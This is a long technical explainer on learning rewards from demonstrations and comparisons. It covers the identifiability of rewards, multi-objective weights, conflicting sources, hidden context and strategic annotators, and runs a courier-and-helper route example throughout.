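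A more serious problem for multi-objective learning is that the method assumes all the demonstrators share one true reward. It treats the person on A and the person on C as pursuing the same goal imperfectly. If they are really the courier and the helper, each doing exactly what they want, the same data still give a weight near 0.5. That weight might be a good compromise, but the method would have reached it by wrongly treating a difference in goals as error by both people.

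## How much of the reward vector can the data determine?

A method can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited data and an exactly correct model of the person, because several different rewards may predict the same data. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would distinguish it from every other reward. Few rewards are fully identifiable, so in practice it matters whether the rewards that the data can't rule out would make the robot behave differently.

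### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrator whom the method assumes to be perfect. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policies unchanged. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

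$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot collects a state's potential on arrival and pays it back on leaving. Over a trajectory of n steps, all the payments in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the robot does not choose, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task can end, the final states need a potential of zero for the ranking to be preserved. The depot that gave 910 points on entry and took 1,000 on exit was an example of shaping with a potential of 1,000. At the assumed discount factor of 0.91, a visit added nothing to the discounted return.

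Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than rescaling and shaping may alter which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open when the expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that the expert maximises reward plus α times the entropy of their choices. Such an expert takes action a with probability exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/α). Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

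$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Demonstrations determine the policy π, but v can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and that the observed policy is optimal for it. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. That is n too few to determine the reward.

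Suppose α = 1 and γ = 0.9 at the junction where the courier turns left on 80% of trips. If the streets beyond are equally valuable, turning left must itself be worth 1.39 more than turning right. If the left street is worth 1.54 more, the two turns themselves are worth the same. If the left street is worth 3 more, turning left is itself worth 1.31 less than turning right, and the courier usually does it because of what follows. However many trips through this junction we observe, we cannot tell which of these cases is true.

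The other two ambiguities disappear if α is known, because an expert with a zero reward would act at random and one with doubled rewards would make fewer mistakes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the data determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in parts of the environment that the expert never visits.

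The h terms in AIRL have exactly the form of a shaping term, so they can absorb this ambiguity and leave g as the reward when AIRL's conditions hold.

### From one reward to a vector

Suppose each component of a reward vector comes with its own unknown potential $\Phi_i$. The weighted sum is then

$$\sum_i w_i\big[r_i+\gamma\,\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)\big] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\Phi_{\mathbf{w}}(s')-\Phi_{\mathbf{w}}(s), \qquad \Phi_{\mathbf{w}}=\sum_i w_i\Phi_i$$

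Suppose a method recovers the courier's reward plus a shaping term from one potential, and the helper's reward plus a shaping term from another. Any weighted sum of the two is then the true weighted reward plus a single shaping term, so it still has the right best policies, provided that the discount factor is the same throughout. Engineers also add shaping deliberately to speed up learning, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) studies it for reward vectors.

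Rescaling a single reward is harmless, but rescaling one component of a reward vector changes what its weight means. With the true counts, route B (4 packages, 3 people helped) is best when the weight on packages is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the learned package reward is ten times too large, B is best only between 0.06 and 0.13, so a user who asks for equal weights gets route A (6 packages, nobody helped) instead of B. Each of the three routes is still best for some weights, but those weights have changed.

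Demonstrations determine only the product of the expert's reward and the expert's β, so they cannot determine the reward's scale. If the courier's β is twice the helper's and the method assumes that the two are equal, the courier's reward comes out twice as large, relative to the helper's, as it should be. Comparisons can correct this error, because an annotator's judgments about mixtures of the two rewards lead the system to halve the courier's weight. The error remains if someone sets the weights by hand, and MORAL's normalisation only roughly corrects it.

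Demonstrations from perfect experts leave a more damaging ambiguity. As in the courier and helper example, two learned rewards can each rank the right policy first while their sum ranks the compromise last. Shaping doesn't cause this problem because it adds the same kind of term to every reward, so the sum is also changed only by shaping. Other changes that preserve each expert's best policy can change which policy is best under the sum.

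### Clips that end in different places

Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can distort an annotator's comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that it changes the return of a finite clip by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. When two clips have the same length and starting state, these changes cancel if the clips also end in the same state. Otherwise, the comparison is off by the discounted difference in potential between their final states.

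In the usual pair of clips, the first has 3 packages and 1 person helped, and the second has 1 package and 3 people helped. Their true scores are equal at a weight of 0.5 on packages. Suppose the second clip ends in the market square, and the learned reward for helping people includes a shaping term with a potential of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, this term raises the second clip's score for helping people from 3 to 4, so the learned scores are equal at a weight of 0.6. A reliable annotator with a weight of 0.55 prefers the first clip. The system then infers that the weight is above 0.6 and sends the robot along route A, although route B is best for this annotator.

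This risk arises when a system learns rewards from demonstrations and then uses them to interpret comparisons, as MORAL does. AIRL's separation of g from h reduces the risk when the conditions for that separation hold. A designer can also reduce it by choosing pairs of clips that start and end in the same places, although this rules out many informative pairs.

### What each kind of data leaves open

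Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data. The table covers a single reward in a fixed environment. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the expert goes |
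| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann or entropy-regularised expert | Shaping, and how reward is divided among chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing of consequence |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale, and in some environments much more |

Every kind of data also leaves open the rewards for steps that cannot happen.

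Noisy comparisons determine more of the reward than error-free ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's error rate on a pair of clips indicates the size of the reward gap between them, whereas a perfect annotator's choices indicate only which clip is better. Suppose a safe street always yields 2 packages, while a risky one yields 5 or 0 with equal probability. A perfect annotator ranks 5 packages above 2, and 2 above 0. A reward that values these outcomes at 3, 2 and 0 respectively fits that ranking, but it favours the safe street, even though the risky one yields 2.5 packages on average. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

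The strong result for clips also requires unusual comparisons, such as one between a single step and no step. Experiments normally compare clips of equal length, which leaves undetermined at least any constant added to the reward at every step.

When outcomes depend on chance, a reward that fits the expert's behaviour in one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose a shortcut is clear on half of all trips, and the true reward is 2 when it is clear and 0 when it is blocked. The expert's behaviour depends only on the average, 1, so rewards of 0 when clear and 2 when blocked fit just as well. In a city where the shortcut is clear 90% of the time, the true rewards average 1.8, but the swapped rewards average 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds differ between the two environments, the learned reward can be essentially anything. The problem arises when rewards depend on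 the next state, so a designer can avoid it by letting the reward depend only on the current state and action.

Two kinds of data complement each other if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Demonstrations do not complement unlimited noisy comparisons of clips in this sense, because the comparisons already determine the whole reward. The practical reason to use demonstrations is therefore that data is limited, a case this theory does not cover.

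A reward vector is harder to recover than a single reward, because an annotator who gives overall preferences reacts only to the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Even knowing that sum exactly does not determine how much of it comes from packages and how much from people, so a method needs other information to separate the two.

### How many comparisons do the weights need?

Cherukuri and Lala (2025) appear to offer a way around this in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*. They try to infer hidden reward vectors from noisy comparisons and state that on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of objectives, are enough to recover the Pareto-optimal trade-offs to within an error of $\varepsilon$.

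Their proof covers an easier problem, learning only the weights when the reward vector is already known, as in the second stage of MORAL. They compute the difference between the two vector returns for each pair of trajectories, $\Delta=\mathbf{R}(\tau_1)-\mathbf{R}(\tau_2)$, and fit the weights to these differences by logistic regression. This requires already knowing the packages and people in each trajectory. The detailed algorithm also takes the reward vector as an input. The objectives must therefore come from some other method.

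Even for the weights, the proof as written does not give the stated rate. It shows that about $d/\varepsilon'^2$ comparisons bring the error in the average loss below $\varepsilon'$, and that the error in the weights is then of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon'}$. A weight error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\varepsilon'$ to be about $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 comparisons per objective instead of 100, ignoring constants. The stated rate is still plausible, because in standard theory for logistic regression the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

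Cherukuri and Lala also argue that no algorithm can do better than $d/\varepsilon^2$. Their construction draws questions at random from d − 1 pairs, only one of which provides much information about the weights, so the bound does not apply to a system that selects its own questions.

The theorem requires the differences Δ to vary in every direction. If each extra package in the clips comes with one extra person helped, the answers determine only the sum of the two weights.

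Training is the larger practical obstacle. To cover all the trade-offs, the algorithm trains about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ policies, one for each sampled set of weights. With ε = 0.1, that means about 10 policies for two objectives and 10,000 for five. Cherukuri and Lala suggest the method for up to 20 objectives, which would require about 10¹⁹ policies at the same ε.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

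Drago and colleagues try to learn the objectives themselves from comparisons alone, with no stated weights. They allow four answers to each comparison: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because the objectives conflict. To support the fourth answer, they cite psychological experiments showing that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and that people who may defer choose more consistently than people who must pick.

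Let δ be the difference between the two trajectories' utility vectors, with one entry per objective. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants a and b set how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and κ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. The example uses a = 1, b = 0 and κ = 0.5.

| Answer | Score | Route A against route C | Route B against a trip with 1 package |
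|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of δ | 3% | 84% |
| Second is better | minus half the sum of δ | 3% | 0.2% |
| Equally good | a | 7% | 11% |
| Incomparable | b + κ√d · std(δ) | 88% | 4% |

The standard deviation, std(δ), measures how much the objectives disagree. Route A has 5 more packages than route C but 5 fewer people helped, so the disagreement is large. Route B beats the poor trip by 3 on both objectives, so they don't disagree. With one objective and only the first two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

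#### Why the fitting problem cannot be convex

Fitting the model means minimising the negative log probability of the observed answers. If this loss is convex in δ and the rewards are linear in the features, an optimiser can find the best fit without getting stuck in a local optimum. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model with these four answers has a convex loss. By "sensible" they mean that, in the limit, clear superiority makes a preference the most likely answer, equality makes "equal" the most likely, and strong conflict makes "incomparable" the most likely.

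They trace the difficulty to a symmetry in which swapping two incomparable trajectories leaves the answer the same. This symmetry rules out convexity. Consider a straight line that runs from one trajectory being far better on packages and far worse on people, through equality, to the opposite extreme. If the loss for every answer is convex along this line, any loss that stays bounded in both directions must be constant.

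1. At both extremes "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability is at least a quarter and its loss is bounded. Its probability is therefore some constant c along the whole line.
2. At the midpoint "equal" must be likelier than "incomparable", so c is below one half.
3. At the extremes "equal" must be less likely than c. A convex loss can only allow this if the probability of "equal" falls to zero in both directions.
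4. The two preferences must then share more than half of the probability at each extreme, with each below c. Both therefore stay above zero, their losses are bounded, and they are constant too.
5. Three constant probabilities that sum to 1 at the extremes also sum to 1 at the midpoint, which leaves nothing for "equal". This contradicts step 2.

An ordinary optimiser may therefore stop at a local optimum that is a poor fit. Drago and colleagues bound the error of any such optimum, but one term in the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they find the best fit by solving many convex problems, but an efficient method for three remains an open problem.

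#### Two objectives, but not three

The model depends on δ only through its sum and standard deviation, so rewards that agree on both fit the data equally well. The sum of the objectives is always identifiable. With two objectives and sufficiently varied comparisons, the data determine everything except which objective is which and how much the two disagree. The size of the disagreement is undetermined because a smaller disagreement with a larger κ predicts the same answers.

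Someone therefore has to guess κ. If the guess is twice the true value, the disagreement comes out half as large, and the routes look like this:

| Route | True packages and people | Learned objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 0 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| B | 4 and 3 | 3.75 and 3.25 |
| C | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 |

Route B still has the highest total, but a user who puts all the weight on the first learned objective gets a weight of 0.75 on packages and 0.25 on people. With a guess ten times too high, the weight on packages can only range from 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot takes route B whatever the user asks for. Guessing too low is worse. A guess of half the true κ would turn "packages only" into a weight of 1.5 on packages and −0.5 on people. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend guessing high. This rules out some trade-offs but, with two objectives, guarantees that the policies found are Pareto-optimal.

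With three objectives, infinitely many reward vectors fit the data. For example, one alternative replaces each of a trip's three totals with twice their average minus that total. A trip with 6 packages, nobody helped and no tiles cleaned becomes −2, 4 and 4, which has the same sum and standard deviation. Training on the first of these objectives alone would penalise deliveries. The policy for equal weights is still correct. For weights close to equal, the policy is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal, but it may not match the trade-off the user asked for. In this example, putting more weight on the first learned objective produces a policy that gives packages less weight. For more extreme weights, the guarantee is only that no other policy is better on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest objective's range. Beyond three objectives, Drago and colleagues call the guarantees vacuous.

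They conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives. That may be too pessimistic, because the ambiguity comes from a score that measures how strongly the objectives disagree but ignores which ones lose. If an annotator instead states a preference exactly when one trajectory is at least as good on every objective, the feature differences they approve of form a cone with one flat side for each objective. Unlimited answers from this annotator would determine all the objectives up to labels and scale, provided the objectives are independent. Real people are less strict and will accept one fewer person helped in exchange for many more packages, so a realistic model probably lies somewhere between the score and this strict rule.

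### Demonstrations under changed conditions

Watching the same expert in a different environment can also reduce the ambiguity. At the courier's junction, roadworks might send both turns to the same street. If the courier still turns left on 80% of trips, the left turn itself is worth 1.39 more than the right. If the courier now turns left half the time, the earlier preference was entirely for the street that the left turn used to lead to.

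Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine an entropy-regularised expert's reward up to a constant. The environments must differ in their discount factors or in how they respond to actions, and differ enough that only a constant shaping term fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping potentials. If non-trivial potentials satisfy both environments, at least two rewards explain everything observed. Environments that barely differ satisfy the condition in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward.

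*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) aims to save expert time by letting the system choose where the expert demonstrates. Each environment provides information about only some directions in the space of possible rewards. The system first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information in the directions where the estimate is least certain. Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. A new environment may bring additional error that no further demonstrations can remove, if the best policy there depends on something that none of the available environments reveals.

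They tested this on sets of 100 small random mazes with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations. The system often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders evenly through such a maze shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable, which rules out shaping terms that would favour some of them.

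In a separate test, ten random environments differed from one another to varying degrees, and the learned reward was tested in 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss was 0.14 for the full method, 0.20 for cycling through the environments and 0.24 for using a single fixed environment. When all ten environments provided the same information, choosing among them made no difference.

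The experts in these tests were programs that played optimally in every maze from the first step, with known randomness. A person in an unfamiliar maze would need time to adapt. Villin and colleagues show that this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal play. To learn a reward vector, the method would need separate demonstrations from the courier and the helper. Even then, it could not determine the scale of one reward relative to the other unless each expert's β were known.

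### Assuming a simple reward

A designer who cannot get new data can choose among the remaining rewards by assuming that the true one has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time. The ambiguity is worse for these rewards because each state has a separate free parameter at every time step.

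They assume, among other things, that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, finds the longest stretch that a constant reward can explain, and then repeats from there. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time. For a courier who delivers all morning and helps people all afternoon, the algorithm would report one change at noon. If the courier's priorities drifted gradually instead, it could report a sudden change that never happened.

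Their other assumption is that the reward at every step combines a few unknown features in changing proportions. This closely resembles a reward vector with changing weights. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so they solve a convex approximation. As with Kishikawa and Arai's factorisation, the features are not unique even when there are few of them. Features for "packages" and "people" fit the data exactly as well as features for "packages plus people" and "packages minus people" if the weights are adjusted.

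A stronger assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If those features are packages delivered and people helped, the reward normally cannot include a bonus at the depot or a potential in the market square, so most of the ambiguity about shaping disappears. But it also cannot include a penalty for breaking a vase, so the assumption excludes real objectives missing from the features as well as false rewards.

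## What happens when the sources contradict each other?

Demonstrations and comparisons, or answers from different people, sometimes support different rewards. This may happen because the learning system models a person incorrectly and misinterprets what they did, in which case correcting the model removes the contradiction. But people may also want different things, and a better model won't remove that contradiction.

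### A demonstrator who has never heard of route A

Suppose someone's true weight on packages is 0.7, which makes route A (6 packages, nobody helped) their best choice. They don't know A exists, so they take route B (4 packages, 3 people helped) over route C (1 package, 5 people helped). Later they see A and B side by side and say A is better. Both choices are sensible, but the system assumes they knew all three routes from the start. It also uses β = 5 for both sources. The table shows how probable each observation is under three possible weights.

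| Weight on packages | Takes B out of A, B and C | Prefers A to B | Both | Both, if only B and C were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The system settles on 0.6, although neither observation alone would lead it there, because A and B tie at that value and each observation has a 50% chance. More data of the same kind only increases the system's confidence in 0.6. After ten such trips and ten such answers, the odds of 0.6 over 0.7 are more than 300,000 to 1. A system with the right list of routes would have favoured 0.7 from the start, as the last column shows.

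Someone with a weight of 0.6 would take A on about half of their trips and prefer B in about half of the comparisons. The chance that they would take B on all ten trips and then prefer A in all ten comparisons is about one in a million. Such a low probability is a warning that the weight may not fit the data, but Bayes' rule only compares the weights with one another, so the designer has to check separately whether even the best one fits.

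*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this type of error, in which the system is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they notice only the flashy packet. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheap packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

The experiments tested five ways the robot's list of options could be wrong, using small grid worlds with lava and simulated people who always picked the best option they knew. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that has the right list.

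| Did the person know the best option? | The robot's list of options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did not change the robot's behavior. A list that is too long can even help when the person knows the best option, because they would have rejected the extra options. The route example belongs in the fourth row. The fifth row is by far the worst, with a maximum regret of 24.7, because the person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list.

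For example, suppose the true weight is still 0.7, but the person knows only route C and a route with no packages and 6 people helped. They take C because it brings at least one package. A robot that assumes they chose among A, B and C sees them pick the route with the fewest packages, so its best estimate of the weight is 0. Adding the missing route to its list would raise the estimate to about 0.4, which is still too low but much closer to 0.7.

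Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt. This guards against the case in the fifth row, but it would not have helped with route A, where the list was already too long. They also report that overly long lists tended to make the robot underconfident. In the route example, the robot is instead overconfident, because it wrongly counts the trip along B as evidence against a high weight on packages.

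### Widening the belief

When nobody knows which source the system has misread, it can retreat to a broader belief. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, start with two finished reward estimates, one from each source, and assume that at least one is wrong. They have in mind a robot that must act now but can learn more later, so it should avoid steps that it cannot undo. For such a robot, they want a distribution over rewards with four properties:

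1. It includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is right about some features.
2. It includes all the trade-offs in between. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, the assistant should also consider the flights that are fairly short and fairly cheap.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, so do the rewards in the distribution.
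4. Each source's preferred behaviour comes up about equally often, even if one source uses larger numbers.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. It generates each sample of the distribution as follows:

1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of trajectories, with a share b from a policy for the first reward and the rest from a policy for the second.
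3. Fit a single reward to the batch with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.5 and the comparisons suggest 0.7. One batch might contain seven trips along B and three along A. The reward fitted to that batch then leads to the same averages as the batch itself, 4.6 packages and 2.1 people helped. Every sampled reward leads to some mixture of A and B like this one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this to prove that, judged by the true reward, following a sampled reward is never worse than following the worse of the two original estimates.

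MIRD has the third and fourth properties but generally lacks the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates policies for the rewards that combine weights from both sources. It has the first two properties but only a weak form of the third. It is guaranteed to preserve the agreed behaviour only if all of those combined rewards also lead to it.

A toy cooking experiment shows the trade-off between MIRD and MIRD-IF. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into either cake or avocado toast, and it cannot reverse any step. One source gives cake a reward of 3, the other gives toast a reward of 3, and both give pasta a reward of 1. With MIRD, the robot makes dough, because the highest-reward dish under either source needs it. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because both sources might be wrong about those dishes, and then pasta would be best. Making dough is more useful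 if one of the sources is right, but leaving the flour alone is safer if both are partly wrong.

Too much caution can stop the robot from doing anything useful. A simpler method puts a normal distribution around the average of the two rewards. When both sources favoured cake, this method still left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the robot made none. Adding the two rewards makes the robot too incautious. In a test where one source favoured toast and the other gave cake a smaller reward, the robot always made toast. MIRD was least affected by this imbalance, though it sometimes led the robot to do nothing. These results come from one tiny kitchen environment, and MIRD needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample, which would take a lot of computation in a realistic environment.

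MIRD is also a poor way to settle a disagreement between two people, because it fits one reward to pooled trajectories. With the courier and the helper as sources, no reward it samples makes the robot prefer B. MIRD-IF can produce one that does, because it can combine the courier's high weight on packages with the helper's high weight on people.

If the designer knows which features a demonstrator neglected, the edited prior of Merker and colleagues keeps more of the information in the demonstrations, because it discards only what they implied about those features.

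### What a single reward learns from a divided group

Suppose that 60% of annotators are couriers, who put a weight of 0.8 on packages, and 40% are helpers, who put a weight of 0.2 on them. Nobody makes mistakes. The system pools the answers without recording who gave them and fits one reward with the Bradley-Terry model.

| Route | Worth to a courier | Worth to a helper | Average over everyone | Share of comparisons won |
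|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.36 | 60% |
| B | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.56 | 50% |
| C | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.76 | 40% |

Route B is worth the most on average, but the learned reward ranks A first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering, "hidden context". They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks options by how often they win against the others, which is a voting rule called the Borda count.

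The Borda count depends on which options are in the pool. A route with 3 packages and 2 people helped is worse than B on both measures, so no one should ever take it, but adding it to the pool moves B from second place to first, ahead of A. Everyone prefers B to the new route, but helpers prefer the new route to A. As a result, B now wins 67% of its comparisons, while A still wins 60%. Whoever chooses the clips can therefore change the result without meaning to.

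Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of options by average worth from such comparisons, because each answer shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. The Bradley-Terry model normally infers that strength from the noise in people's answers, so it treats a 60–40 split as a slight preference that everybody shares, even when the split comes from two groups with strong, opposite views. The single reward still ranks options correctly if the hidden differences behave like random noise of the same kind for every option.

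When sources conflict, the learned reward is most likely to leave out the strong needs of a minority. In one example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most students a little time but makes a few less likely to hear about money they badly need.

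Other fitting rules can avoid some of the odd results. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a rule for weighted-sum rewards that breaks fewer of the standard requirements for a fair vote than the Bradley-Terry fit does, but it still produces a single ranking for everybody.

### Keeping several rewards

If the system knows who gave each answer, it can group people with similar weights, as SVSL-P does. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to do without that information. Their method, POPL, treats every comparison as a separate objective, which a candidate reward passes if it scores the preferred trajectory higher. "Pareto-optimal" then refers to the comparisons a candidate passes, not to packages and people. The method begins with a random population of candidates and selects among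 them:

1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Go through them in order, each time keeping only the candidates that pass. If none of the remaining candidates pass, skip that comparison.
3. Stop when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, and copy a survivor into the next population.
4. Reshuffle and repeat until the new population is full, then add small random changes and start again.

If a courier's answer, "A is better than C", comes first, every candidate with a weight below 0.5 on packages drops out. No remaining candidate is consistent with the helper's opposite answer later, so the method skips it. Another shuffle may put the helper's answer first. Over many shuffles, the population keeps candidates for both groups instead of shifting towards the majority's preferences.

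POPL can also select policies directly. In a small maze where half the simulated annotators preferred the top door and half the bottom one, it found good policies for both groups. A baseline that trained many policies on the pooled comparisons served only one group. On simulated robot arms, where one group wanted speed and the other wanted slow, safe movement, POPL tended to find better policies for each group and fairer compromises. The system needs a few comparisons from a new user to choose a policy for them.

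Keeping each group's reward whole also has an advantage over storing a range of opinions about each step. Suppose couriers like the first and second streets, helpers like the third, and the groups are equally large. Each street pleases half the people, so the range of opinions is the same for all three. But a trip along the first two gives couriers everything they want and helpers nothing, while a trip along the first and third gives each group something. Only a system that keeps each group's reward together can distinguish these trips.

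Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if annotators answer without error, the best policy for each group in POPL is Pareto-optimal on the comparisons. With real annotators, a candidate can survive because it is the only one that agrees with a mistaken answer. POPL cannot distinguish a rare mistake from the preference of a small minority. All the groups in the maze and robot tests were artificial.

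### Annotators who answer strategically

So far everyone has answered honestly, but under the Borda count the helpers in the table have a reason to lie. If they all claim to prefer B to C, B wins 70% of its comparisons and overtakes A, and the helpers get a route worth 3.2 to them instead of 1.2. In this case the lie also raises the average value over everyone, but that isn't guaranteed.

Averaging people's weights has the same weakness. Suppose three people have weights of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3 on packages. The average is 0.55, so the robot takes B. If the first person answers as though only packages mattered, the average rises to 0.62 and the robot takes A. MORAL does not allow negative weights, which kept an annotator who wanted broken vases from getting them, but this rule would not prevent this exaggeration.

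*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method for combining diverse preferences. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, and the paper also proves that, with k annotators, every such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in its worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between only two options.

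Their own method leaves people a small incentive to lie. It estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature, and plans for the worst case within the remaining uncertainty. In the example with three people, the median stays at 0.55 however much the first person exaggerates. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person answers more questions. If the number of people also grows, the policy approaches the best one.

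These guarantees require that the robot can set the average of each feature independently of the others. If the features are packages and people helped, the robot must be able to maximise both at once. That rules out the trade-off between A, B and C, so the guarantees don't cover the situation that multi-objective methods are for.

Handing each decision to a randomly drawn person also removes the incentive to lie. With 60% couriers and 40% helpers, the robot would take route A on 60% of trips and route C on the rest, averaging 4 packages delivered and 2 people helped. Route B delivers as many packages and helps one more person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that the loss from this rule has no upper limit in the worst case, but they found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices,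 about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The worst case requires a small group with very strong preferences and a large opposing group that barely cares, a pattern that did not appear in those four sets.

They also show that ordinary pooled training behaves on average like this random draw if the trained model chooses in proportion to the learned probabilities. If the annotators also make no errors, pooled training gives nobody a reason to lie. The helpers' lie worked because the robot instead always took the top-ranked route.

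Demonstrators can exaggerate too. A method that matches the average of two people's demonstrations is easy to manipulate. If one person wants the robot to deliver 5 packages and knows the other will deliver 4, they can deliver 6 to bring the average to 5. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, even over whole trajectories. But they also point out that demonstrations can have real consequences. A helper who spends a working day exaggerating has to live with that day's results. If people care enough about those results compared with the robot's later behaviour, they do best by demonstrating honestly under any method.

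This favours recordings of real work over staged demonstrations, and over comparisons, in which people lose nothing by answering falsely. A designer can use payments to make false answers costly, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does for resource allocation problems, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

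A few checks can help find the cause of a contradiction, though most need a record of who gave each answer. The simplest is to ask people the same question again, because some answers do not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent annotators in two datasets of judgments about chatbots. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so averaging over more people would not remove it. However, filtering out inconsistent annotators can exclude people who found the question hard for good reasons.

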